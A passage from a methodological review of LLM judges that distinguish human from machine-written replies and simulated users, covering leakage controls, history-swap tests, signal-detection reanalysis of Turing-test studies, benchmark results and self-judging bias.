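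Comparing a text with itself also can't show whether the judge favours, say, polite or wordy users, because both copies are equally polite and wordy. A better check is to pair conversations from two different real users, as Kissane and colleagues did.

### Showing the judge more examples

An LLM judge usually sees each transcript on its own, so it lacks the sense of the range of human and machine writing that people get from reading many. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested whether this matters. When GPT-4 judged Turing test transcripts one at a time, it was right only 36.4% of the time. They then gave it 50 randomly chosen transcripts in sequence, keeping each one in the prompt with GPT-4's verdict, confidence and reasons, and its accuracy was 58%. They never told GPT-4 whether its verdicts were right.

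The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72% even if the verdicts are independent, which they aren't because GPT-4 could see its earlier answers. The experiment also doesn't show what caused the gain. GPT-4 may have learned to recognise machines that appeared more than once, or adjusted how often it called a text human. When asked afterwards, it described a shift from grammar towards humour, inconsistency and personal detail, but such descriptions are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdicts.

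Rathi and colleagues write that this result nearly matches the 58.2% accuracy of people who read the same kind of transcripts. But in their results section, they report those readers' accuracy as 48.6%, and 58.2% as the share of real humans whom the readers judged to be human, so the claim that GPT-4 caught up with people is doubtful. If 48.6% is correct, GPT-4 did better than the readers in this run, though the interval is too wide to be sure.

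Results differ on how much labelled examples help a judge, though they should help more than unlabelled ones. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tested whether Qwen3-14B could separate human from machine-written Reddit texts. The model ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one 49.8% of the time without examples and 50.2% with 16, where guessing would give 50%. But in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), two examples were enough for a prompted model to classify all 24 human and 25 DeepSeek texts correctly.

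The second test used only 49 texts, so even with no errors, the true accuracy could be as low as about 93%. That is still far from guessing, so sample size doesn't explain the disagreement. The two tests used different kinds of text, and perhaps the DeepSeek passages had a more obvious common style. Examples from one generator may also teach the judge patterns specific to that generator. In that case, a tester who switches to a new generator would need new examples.

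### A reply that fits is not necessarily human

A close fit with the conversation is not a reliable sign that a reply came from a real user. In Wang and colleagues' chat data, two models' replies scored higher for fit than the real ones. On Reddit, the real replies were among the highest-scoring, along with those of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B.

People often ignore what an assistant has just offered, which is one likely reason for the chat result. In the rain example, the assistant offered to explain the water cycle, and the generated reply accepted. It scored 1.0 for immediate target, while the real user's question about drinking rain scored 0.9. A judge that picked the better-fitting reply would have been wrong. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues tell the judge not to penalise a change of subject that is plausible for the user.

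To check whether the judge is simply choosing the reply that fits better, a tester can score fit separately and group the pairs by which reply scores higher. If the judge is right in 90% of the pairs where the real reply fits better, but in only 20% of those where the generated reply does, it is mostly choosing the better fit. Its overall accuracy would then depend on the proportion of each kind of pair and be a poor measure of how human the generated replies seem.

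### When the evidence gives the answer away

Grounding can also make the test too easy, most obviously when the history contains the target reply and the judge only has to find the matching text. Keeping the target conversation out of the history, as Wang and colleagues do, prevents most of this. But people paste the same question into several conversations, and on Reddit they quote each other, so a tester should also search the history for near-copies. A summary can also leak the target reply if its writer has read the target conversation.

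Leaks can also help the generator. In MirrorBench, the simulator receives a summary of the user's tone as well as their goal, drawn from the same conversation it has to imitate. The test therefore measures how well a model can recreate a conversation from a description, which is probably easier than predicting what the same user would do in a new one.

If a simulator copies a recorded message that the real developer wrote, a judge that calls the message human is right about who wrote it, but the tester counts this as a success for the simulator. SWE-Together's simulator relies on recorded messages and may have gained from this on single turns.

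Kim and colleagues also reworded the recordings and compared the simulators' replies with the reworded versions. On single replies, SWE-Together's similarity score fell from 51.3 to 48.1 out of 100, and SWE-WhatIf's fell from 53.2 to 49.5. SWE-Interact, whose replies are more general, went from 35.0 to 35.8. Some of the first two simulators' advantage therefore came from matching the exact wording or order of the recordings.

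To detect copying, Wang and colleagues scan each candidate for runs of five words or word fragments that also occur in the history or the current conversation, then show the matches to the judge, which decides whether they matter. The judge treats repeating someone's words to answer them as normal, but heavily penalises lifting a sentence from the user's history. This works better than a ban on all overlap, because people have favourite phrases and a good simulator should sometimes use them.

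Length is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues tell the judge to treat it as part of a person's style, while Hathidara and colleagues tell the judge to ignore it. Both choices can make sense. A user who always writes five words probably didn't write a message of fifty. But if the generator's messages are long because of a setting that the tester could easily change, the tester learns little else about the generator from the judge's success. A judge told to ignore length may still use it, so it is more reliable to check how often the rule "pick the shorter message" gives the right answer. If the rule does as well as the judge, the judge may be using only length.

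Formatting and dates can also reveal which text is generated. Simulators sometimes put a label such as "User:" before a message, which Hathidara and colleagues forbid in their prompt. If the real messages are from 2018 and a generated one mentions a later event, the judge can identify it without knowing anything about how people write. The tester should remove labels and timestamps, use the same formatting for both texts, and tell the generator when the conversation is taking place.

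### Swapping in another person's history

Even when nothing leaks, a judge can be highly accurate without using the history, because it may recognise the generated reply from general signs of machine writing. To check for this, the tester can rerun the judge with another user's history, keeping the conversation and both replies the same. If accuracy doesn't fall, the judge is probably not using the history as evidence about the person.

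Researchers have used similar controls on personalised models, which adapt their output to a user. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) distinguishes between swapping a user's history for a random user's and hiding it. Swapping measures how sensitive the model is to the wrong history, while hiding measures whether the right history helps compared with none. A random swap also changes the subject matter, which alone may explain a drop in accuracy.

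*Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the replacement comes from another user but has similar content and about equal relevance to the current request. For a judge, the best replacement would be the history of someone who discussed similar subjects at similar length. The table uses invented accuracies to show how a tester could read the results.

| Own history | Similar user's history | No history | Likely explanation |
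|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | The judge doesn't use the history, or finds nothing useful in it |
| 75% | 75% | 65% | The history helps as a sample of human writing or of the subject |
| 75% | 65% | 65% | The judge uses something specific to the person |
| 75% | 60% | 75% | The wrong history misleads the judge, but the right one adds nothing |

The last row shows why hiding the history isn't enough. A tester who tried only that would conclude that the judge ignores it.

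Because the judge sees the same pairs each time, the tester can count how many verdicts change. Suppose that after a swap, 24 of 200 verdicts go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, and if the swap made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The tester should also run the judge twice with the correct history, since some verdicts may change even when the input is identical.

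The control can fail to detect that a judge uses the history. If the generated replies are so obviously artificial that the judge is right 99% of the time without the history, a swap has little effect on the verdicts, though the 1–7 ratings may still shift. Two users may also write so similarly that swapping their histories makes no difference.

A more direct test uses only human replies. Several people often reply to the same Reddit post, so the tester can show the judge two of these replies, along with the history of one of the writers, and ask which reply that person wrote. General signs of machine writing can't help the judge here. If it still does clearly better than 50%, and its accuracy falls to chance when the tester swaps in the history of an unrelated user with similar interests, it can recognise something about the individual. Otherwise, its verdicts in the main test are better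 read as judgments of whether a reply sounds human, even if the prompt asks about a particular person.

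## How accurate LLM judges are when the answer is known

When the tester knows who wrote each text, the accuracy of LLM judges has ranged from below 40% to above 95%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the machines the judges had to recognise. Some of the lowest scores also came from judges that could tell people from machines fairly well but labelled nearly everyone human.

### The first two studies

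Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges on 500 transcripts of Turing tests, in which a person questions a hidden witness that is either another person or a machine. GPT-4 identified the witness correctly 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, while the people who had asked the questions were right 64.8% of the time.

GPT-4 judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human 70.9% of the time and real people to be human only 34.8% of the time. It distinguished between the two but tended to give the wrong verdict on each. A judge that leans heavily towards one verdict can also score below 50% if most of the texts belong to the other side, but that doesn't explain GPT-4's result, because a leaning would have moved both figures in the same direction.

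People who only read the transcripts made the same mistake with that witness. There are two conflicting figures for these readers' overall accuracy. The correct one is 48.6%, because the follow-up paper reports that they were 16.2 percentage points less accurate than the interrogators.

For the 2025 follow-up, Rathi and colleagues collected 616 new games, 395 with a machine as the witness and 221 with a person. The machines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, with GPT-4o given one of nine prompts. GPT-4o was also the judge, and read each transcript separately with the same instructions as the human readers. It correctly identified 92% of the human witnesses but only 25% of the machines. Because there were more machines than people, its overall accuracy was (0.92 × 221 + 0.25 × 395) / 616, or 49%.

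### Sensitivity and response bias

GPT-4o could partly distinguish people from machines, although its accuracy was only 49%. It called 92% of the people human and 75% of the machines, whereas a judge that guessed would call both human equally often. Its accuracy was low because it called 81% of all witnesses human in a test where 64% of them were machines.

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. Suppose that the judge's impression of how human the witness seems in each transcript is a number. The numbers for people form a bell curve, and the numbers for machines form another of the same width, centred lower. The judge says "human" whenever the number is above some cut-off.

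Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the cut-off lies. A judge with a very low cut-off calls almost everything human, however far apart the curves are. The tester can work out the sensitivity from the two pass rates:

d′ = z(pass rate of humans) − z(pass rate of machines)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. For GPT-4o, this gives:

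d′ = z(0.92) − z(0.75) ≈ 1.405 − 0.674 ≈ 0.73

A judge that can't tell people from machines has a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 0.73 and a cut-off halfway between the two centres, a judge would be right about 64% of the time on both human and machine texts. In a paired test, where it picks the text with the higher number, it would be right about 70% of the time. A judge with the same d′ can therefore score 49%, 64% or 70%, depending on the cut-off and the form of the test.

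The table shows the same calculation for the people in the 2025 study. The last column shows where the cut-off was relative to the halfway point, and a negative value means they leaned towards "human".

| Judge | Right about people | Right about machines | Overall accuracy | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Human readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
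| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o was 11 points less accurate than the human readers, but about as sensitive. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity (d′) runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.0, which includes the values for both groups of people. The pass rates show that GPT-4o was a worse judge with the cut-off it used, but they don't support the conclusion Rathi and colleagues draw from the accuracies, that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines.

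The overall d′ also averages over machines that were very easy and very hard to recognise. The next table gives separate results for ELIZA and for GPT-4o with its most successful persona prompt, which told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes.

| Witness | GPT-4o: pass rate | GPT-4o: d′ | Human readers: pass rate | Human readers: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 92% | | 73% | |
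| ELIZA | 16% | 2.40 | 12% | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o with the persona prompt | 95% | −0.24 | 84% | −0.38 |

GPT-4o recognised ELIZA easily despite its bias towards answering "human", but it could not tell the persona-prompted witness from real people. It judged this witness human slightly more often than it did real people, though the gap of 3 points is small enough to be due to chance. A different cut-off wouldn't help, because the two curves lie almost on top of each other.

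GPT-4o's stated reasons for its verdicts suggest why. It was much more likely than the human judges to mention politeness and perfect grammar when it called a witness a machine, and an informal tone or humour when it called a witness human. The persona prompt changed exactly these features. Self-judging bias may have contributed, since the witness was also GPT-4o, but the same prompt also fooled the human readers.

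As a judge, GPT-4o was more often right when it was more confident, which gives some support to the SimulatorArena rule of settling inconsistent verdicts by confidence. It was also less accurate on longer transcripts.

### Correcting a leaning

Telling judges how many of the texts are human may not remove a leaning toward one answer. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested this with human judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025). The judges had to say whether single responses came from a person or a machine, and in conversations they were right about 66% of the human responses and 47% of the machine ones. When the researchers told a new group of judges that half of the responses were human, the results didn't change significantly.

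LLM judges may follow such an instruction better than people do, but a tester doesn't have to rely on it. A paired test avoids the problem, and if the judge gives ratings, the tester can choose the cut-off afterwards using texts with known sources.

### When accuracy ranks the judges wrongly

The speech study, *Human or Machine?*, shows that accuracy can be misleading when judges are biased toward different answers. Nine LLM judges averaged 45.3% accuracy, and people averaged 72.8%. The test set had 430 dialogues in Chinese or English: 142 between two people, 144 between a person and a voice assistant, and 144 in which text-to-speech programs read out both parts of a script.

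Two thirds of the dialogues therefore involved a machine. A judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models did. The table shows three of those models. The d′ values compare human dialogues with those involving a voice assistant.

| Judge | Right about people | Right about voice assistants | Right about text-to-speech | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
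| People | 70.3% | 83.6% | 63.8% | 72.8% | 1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 72.9% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 0.81 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11.3% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 56.5% | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o (audio version) | 96.5% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 41.2% | 1.20 |

SeaLLMs-Audio scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o but had no useful ability to tell people from voice assistants. It scored well because it called nearly everything a machine, which was the right answer for most of the dialogues. GPT-4o was much better at telling the two apart, even better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lost most of its points because it called nearly everything human.

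GPT-4o recognised only one of the 144 text-to-speech dialogues. Many of their scripts were lightly edited real conversations. GPT-4o may have relied mostly on what the speakers said rather than how they sounded, which would explain why it could recognise an assistant but not a synthetic voice.

The recordings did contain enough information for a model to judge them more accurately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models, on dialogues that people had rated for 18 features such as rhythm, emotion and excessive politeness. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 96.0%.

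### Group chats and live questioning

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models together in chat rooms of four. After talking for three minutes on any subject, each participant, human or machine, had to name the humans among the other three. The 17 people were 72.1% accurate, and the models 46.9%. The models named too many of the others as human.

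The paper does not make entirely clear what these percentages measure. It defines a correct answer as one that names every human and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. But it also reports that people found 65.8% of the humans, and that half of the participants they named as human were human. Those figures fit an accuracy of 72.1% if the score counts each verdict separately and about 28% of the other participants were human.

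In that case, someone who called nobody human would also have scored 72.1%, because people's "human" verdicts were wrong as often as they were right. People still told humans from machines far better than chance, calling 66% of the humans human but only about 25% of the machines, a d′ of about 1.1.

The models judged poorly even though there were plenty of clues. The machines' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged 5.3 words, and contained about half as many spelling mistakes. However, all four judges were small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and three belonged to model families from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well larger judges would do.

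*When machines judge humanness* (2025) tested seven models as judges in live conversations, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before giving its verdict. In 238 tests, the judges correctly identified a machine only three times, although being able to ask questions could in principle give them an advantage over judges that read a transcript.

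On average, these judges gave machines an 88% probability of being human and people a 78% probability. They leaned towards "human" in both cases, and more strongly for machines than for people. The judges asked mostly about feelings, memory and behaviour, and often justified their verdicts by how authentic the participant's personality or emotions seemed. A language model can easily write convincing answers to such questions, so asking them may not have helped the judges much.

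### Inverse Turing Bench

The best comparison of different judges comes from *Inverse Turing Bench*, because Hager and colleagues gave every judge the same 557 pairs of dialogues and the same prompt. The pairs come from a Turing test in which each interrogator spent up to five minutes questioning a person and a machine side by side. In the prompt, the researchers told the judges to ignore what the interrogator wrote. The table gives each model's best result across the reasoning settings the researchers tried.

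| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.1% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, so GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were clearly more accurate than the people who had asked the questions. More reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% with no reasoning and 77.9% with maximum reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%.

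The type of machine mattered far more. The machines were ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-405B, and the last two were also tested with a persona prompt. The prompt describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a full stop, leaves out apostrophes, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words.

| Judge | Without persona prompt (286 pairs) | With persona prompt (271 pairs) |
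|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The overall score of 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 averages near-perfect accuracy on one group and results not far above guessing on the other, so it would have been much higher or lower with a different mix of machines. Among machines without a persona prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 still gets 94.7% of pairs right when the 61 pairs with ELIZA are left out, so ELIZA isn't the reason for the high scores in that group.

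Even with the persona prompt, both models stayed slightly above 50%, while people usually picked the machine. With 271 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the models probably do slightly better than guessing.

GPTZero's accuracy was about the same with the persona prompt as without it, so the prompt had not removed every difference between people and machines. In the earlier table of strong and weak judges, the dialogues with a persona prompt belong in the cell where differences exist and the LLM judge misses most of them.

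GPTZero was right on only 59.0% of the pairs with ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. ELIZA's sentences don't have those patterns because it isn't a language model, though any reader who follows the conversation can see that it is a machine.

The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and its Hugging Face page explains how to submit predictions for a new judge. A high score would mean less if the judge had trained on these dialogues. Hager and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a small language model, reached 78.5% after training on labelled examples from the benchmark, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 reached without labelled examples.

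### Why simulated users are easier to recognise

Judges usually do much better with simulated users than with the witnesses in Turing tests. *MIMESIS* reports Turing distances for 13 simulators on the SimulatorArena tasks. They range from 38.7, for the larger of the two simulators the researchers trained, to the maximum of 50, for two older simulators. GPT-5.5 has a distance of 48.7.

The judge was almost certainly right in most pairs in these tests, since a distance of 48.7 would otherwise mean that it mistook GPT-5.5 for the real user in nearly 99% of pairs. If so, it recognised even the best simulator about 89% of the time.

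The distances are also larger than most of the ones Dou and colleagues got with GPT-4o as the judge, which ranged from 5.1 to 40.6. Simulators probably haven't become less realistic since then. A stronger judge could explain the increase, and so could differences in what the simulators knew about the real user, such as the typical length of that user's messages. The description of the test in *MIMESIS* doesn't name the judge, so the two sets of distances can't show whether simulators have improved.

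### Testing the explanations

Judges may do better with simulated users partly because these tests normally use pairs, which remove the effect of a judge's leaning toward one answer. For GPT-4o in the 2025 study, pairing should raise accuracy by about 20 points, from 49% to 70%. But pairing doesn't help a judge that can't tell human replies from generated ones. On the pairs in *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.9% and GPT-4 48.3%, no better than guessing. Their scores on single transcripts in 2024 were lower, at 31.4% and 36.4%, but those were different transcripts.

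Persona prompts explain more. In a test where the judge, the instructions and the form of the comparison stayed the same, adding a persona prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's Turing distance from 45.8 to 9.0. The distances in *MIMESIS* are similar to the one without a persona prompt. Simulated users are generally given a goal, and many still write like assistants, whereas the persona prompt was meant only to make a machine pass as a person.

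Hager and colleagues also note that interrogators in a Turing test often ask questions designed to expose a machine. Turing test transcripts should therefore be more revealing than ordinary conversations with an assistant, yet judges recognise the simulated users in ordinary conversations more easily. A difference in the machines explains this more plausibly than a difference in the available evidence.

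But a casual style may not be enough for a simulated user. In a Turing test, a witness can get by with short answers to small talk. A user who wants help with a task also has to decide what to reveal, when to reveal it and how to react to mistakes. On RealUserSim, another benchmark in *MIMESIS*, Claude Opus 5 matched the real user's persona in 96.0% of conversations but matched the pace in only 72.5%.

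*MIMESIS* trained its simulator to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or not answering a question. This reduced the simulator's Turing distance only from 41.0 to 38.7. The judge must have had other clues, and the results don't show what they were.

There is less evidence about grounding. The judge in SimulatorArena sees none of the person's earlier conversations, so distances close to 50 are possible without any evidence about the individual. Wang and colleagues gave their judge a user's history and compared its accuracy with that of people, but the effect of the history can't be isolated because their generators and conversations differ too much from those in the other studies.

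Newer judges are better, at least among the large models. On the same 557 pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's models rose from 39.9% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75.9% with GPT-5.5. Two recent but smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 35B, did no better than guessing. Model size and age also help explain the low averages in the group chats and the speech study, where most of the judges were small or came from 2025 or earlier.

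Some of the improvement may be specific to the generators in the benchmark. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges were released after GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-405B, and may have been trained on text from these models. A judge might therefore do worse against a generator released around the same time as itself. The results in *MIMESIS* suggest that recent models are still easy to recognise when they play a user without much disguise, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both had distances above 42. None of these studies tests a recent judge against a recent generator that was given a carefully written persona prompt.

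### The judges tested so far

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are the strongest judges with published results on the Turing test transcripts. Kim and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-6 Luna, for their simulated developers. *MIMESIS* also includes verdicts by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these models compared replies from two simulators. Neither reply was human, so there was no right answer against which to measure the judges' accuracy.

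None of these studies used the strongest public models at the end of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as judges. These models may well do better than Claude Opus 4.6, but machines without a persona prompt could show only a small improvement, because Claude Opus 4.6 already recognises 95.8% of them. The 271 pairs with a persona prompt would be a more useful test. If a new judge scored 90% on those pairs, a score near 50% on a new simulator would be much better evidence that the simulator is realistic than the same score from a judge that gets 59% on the pairs.

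## Measuring whether a judge favours its own or a related model's replies

Many judges in these tests read text from their own developer's models. If a judge treats such text differently, its accuracy on that text is a poor guide to its accuracy on text from other generators, and it may rank generators from different developers in the wrong order.

Self-judging bias is a systematic difference in how a judge treats text from itself or a related model, beyond what other judges find in the same text. In a human-or-generated test, a judge favours a generator if it calls that generator's replies human more often than expected from unrelated judges' verdicts. The bias can also go the other way, because a judge that recognises its own writing habits may identify its own text as generated unusually often. Both differ from self-preference, which concerns quality, so a judge could rate its own reply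 as excellent and still think it too polished to be human.

### Other reasons for a high pass rate

A judge may call 73% of its own model's replies human without favouring them. It may be lenient, like the audio version of GPT-4o in the speech study *Human or Machine?*, which called 73% of the voice assistants human, but also nearly all the people. It may be poor at telling people from machines, like Voxtral Mini in the same study, which did little better than guess. Or the replies may be convincing, in which case other judges would call them human too.

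Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate similar explanations for quality ratings with a regression. Adapted to pass rates, their equation becomes:

z(pass rate) = a + b × h + γ

The function z is the one used earlier to calculate sensitivity. For each judge, a is its leniency and b is how strongly its verdicts respond to differences between sources. For each source, h is how human its text seems to unrelated judges or to people. The last term, γ, is the self-judging bias, which applies only when the judge reads text from its own or a related model. It is positive if the judge favours that text and negative if the judge identifies it as generated unusually often.

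### Crossing judges with generators

To estimate γ, the tester gives several judges the same set of human replies and replies from several generators, including the judges' own models. In the invented example below, judge A and generator A are the same model, as are judge B and generator B.

| | Passes generator A | Passes generator B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
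| **Judge B** | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The difference of differences is (60 − 40) − (45 − 45) = 20 points. Subtracting within each row removes the effect of a judge's leniency, since a lenient judge passes more replies from both generators. Subtracting one row's gap from the other's removes the effect of one generator being more convincing than the other, since both judges read the same replies.

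The two judges' results give only the sum of their biases, so they don't show which judge is biased. The generators may be equally convincing, with judge A favouring its own by 20 points. Generator A may instead be 20 points more convincing, in which case judge A is right and judge B's bias towards generator B cancels the difference. Or each judge may favour its own generator by 10 points.

A third judge, C, from another developer can help show which judge is biased. If judge C passes 50% of the replies from each generator, the two generators are probably equally convincing and judge A is biased. If it passes 55% from generator A and 35% from generator B, judge B is biased. Judge C may have its own bias, such as treating long replies as generated, so several unrelated judges are better than one.

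Comparing generated replies with real ones can help show which judge is biased, because no judge is related to the people who wrote the real replies. Suppose judge A passes 50% of the real replies and judge B passes 55%. Generator A then scores 10 percentage points above real people with judge A but 10 points below them with judge B, while generator B scores 10 points below them with both. This suggests that judge A is biased. If judge A instead passes 70% of the real replies, generator A scores 10 points below real people with both judges. Generator B scores 30 points below them with judge A but only 10 points below with judge B, so judge B looks biased.

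If judge B also passes 45% of the real replies, it is probably guessing. There may then be no bias, because judge A could have detected a difference between the generators that judge B missed.

Percentages can also mislead when one judge is much more lenient than another. A judge that scores replies the same way as judge A but has a lower cut-off might pass 96% and 90% instead of 60% and 40%. The gaps are 6 and 20 points, so the difference of differences is 14 points, although neither judge is biased. Converting the pass rates with z before subtracting avoids this.

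The design also needs many replies. With 100 from each generator, the 20-point result in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points if the verdicts are independent. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 replies from each generator. Somewhat fewer may be enough, because the judges read the same replies and probably find the same ones difficult.

### The GPT-4 reversal

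The best-known apparent case of a model favouring its own text comes from a 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged the most successful GPT-4 witness human 70.9% of the time and real people 34.8% of the time. This doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 favours its own text, because human readers of the same transcripts also judged that witness human more often than they did real people (78% against 58.2%). GPT-3.5 also judged GPT-4 witnesses human more often than it did real people.

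GPT-4's gap was 36 points and the readers' was 20, which leaves 16 points to explain. However, the reported percentages and significance test imply only about 55 transcripts of this witness, so the margin of error is probably around 15 points. The extra 16 points could also reflect a general difference between language models and people as judges.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 can't show whether GPT-4 favours replies from its own or related models, because OpenAI made both judges and any bias they share towards its models would cancel out. The two judges agreed on 69% of verdicts, while GPT-4 and the human readers agreed on only 56%. Judges from other developers would have been a better control.

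In *Inverse Turing Bench*, none of the witnesses was a model related to Qwen 3.6 35B, yet it picked the machine as the human in 54.4% of pairs. A judge can evidently favour machine replies even when they don't come from a related model.

The 2025 follow-up gives no sign of self-favouring either. Even after allowing for its leniency as a judge, GPT-4o was no worse than human readers at telling the persona-prompted GPT-4o witness from real people.

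### Crossed tests with missing results

Several studies come close to testing every judge model on every model's replies. In Di Maio and colleagues' group chats, four language models acted as both participants and judges. People were right 64.1% to 74.1% of the time, depending on which model they were judging, which gives a rough measure of how recognisable each model was. The AI judges' accuracy varied little between models.

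But the published breakdown pools all the AI judges, which could hide a large bias. Suppose each model supplies a quarter of the judges and is 20 points worse at recognising its own text. Pooled accuracy would then fall by 5 points on every model's text, and no model would stand out. A breakdown by judge as well as by participant would show the bias.

Hager and colleagues had many judges read the same dialogues, in which the model witnesses came from OpenAI and Meta. Their data can show whether GPT-5.5 favours other OpenAI models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as an unrelated judge and LLaMA-405B as an unrelated generator for comparison. Because none of the witnesses was an Anthropic model, the data can't show how Claude treats its own text.

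The results with and without a persona prompt already limit how large a bias towards its own or a related model's replies could be. GPT-5.5 made only 19 mistakes on the 286 pairs without a persona prompt. OpenAI's models were the witnesses in 150 of these pairs, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on at most 19 of those 150 (12.7%).

With the persona prompt, half the pairs involve GPT-4.5 and half involve LLaMA-405B. GPT-5.5 was 1.5 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 overall. If it had been 20 points worse on GPT-4.5, it would have had to be about 17 points better on LLaMA-405B to produce that overall gap, which is possible but seems unlikely. Hager and colleagues call for tests of newer judges on current models from the same developer and from others.

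Hathidara and colleagues found in MirrorBench that when GPT-4o simulated the user, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges picked the simulated user over the real one more than half the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The researchers suggest that the judges may favour replies from their own model family, or that they may apply the instructions differently.

In a separate experiment on the ChatbotArena conversations, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, users simulated by Claude had a win rate of 65% against real users, and those simulated by GPT-4o had a win rate of 50%. On ClariQ, the figures were 62% and 42%. Claude's simulated users may have been more convincing, or the judge may have favoured them. To find out, a tester would need to know how often GPT-4o or GPT-5 picks Claude's simulated users. If those judges also gave Claude's simulated users a win rate 15 to 20 points higher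 than GPT-4o's, the gap would no longer suggest that Claude favours its own.

Any advantage Claude's text had in the unlabelled comparison did not carry over to another measure in the same study. When Claude 4 Sonnet scored how similar simulated users were to labelled real ones, it rated its own lower than GPT-4o's in all four collections, for example 0.445 against 0.554 on ChatbotArena. This contradicts the paper's summary, which ranks Claude among the top two on every judge-based measure.

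The researchers also report that Claude's scores correlate with people's, but a correlation can't rule out self-favouring. If a judge added the same bonus to every score for its own simulator, the correlation for that simulator wouldn't change.

### A full cross on longer texts

Few studies appear to have directly measured self-judging bias in telling human from generated text. The most complete one here is *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025). They took 1,000 human texts and had six models each write 1,000 texts with similar themes and style. The same models then judged whether a person or a language model wrote each text.

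The table gives F1 scores for the largest model from each developer. F1 combines missed texts and false alarms into one number, up to 100. The human texts were the same throughout, so differences within a column come from how well the judge detected each generator's texts.

| Generator | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 70B as judge | Qwen2 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **71.4** | 57.3 | 64.1 |
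| Llama 70B | 67.3 | **68.1** | 59.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7 | 57.8 | **68.2** |

Each of these judges did best on its own text. Comparing Llama with a second judge tests whether its result is more than a general difference between generators. With GPT-4o as the second judge and Qwen's text as the neutral source, Llama scored 10.3 points higher on its own text than on Qwen's, while GPT-4o scored 4.6 points higher on Llama's than on Qwen's, a difference of 5.7 points. With Qwen as the second judge and GPT-4o's text as the neutral source, the difference is about 16 points.

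The same calculation gives 14 and 4 points for Qwen, and 9 and −1 for GPT-4o. The evidence for GPT-4o is therefore weaker and depends on the comparison judge.

Five of the six models scored highest on their own text. The exception, GPT-4o mini, scored 61.0 on its own text and 61.9 on Qwen2 72B's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Models also seem to have an advantage on text from related models, at least in the Llama family. Three of the four judges from other developers had the most trouble detecting the smaller Llama model's texts, but Llama 70B detected them more easily than texts from any GPT or Qwen model.

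The judges were more likely to label their own text as generated than as human, which is the opposite of self-favouring. If the same holds for simulated users, a judge related to the generator will make the generator's replies look less realistic than an unrelated judge would.

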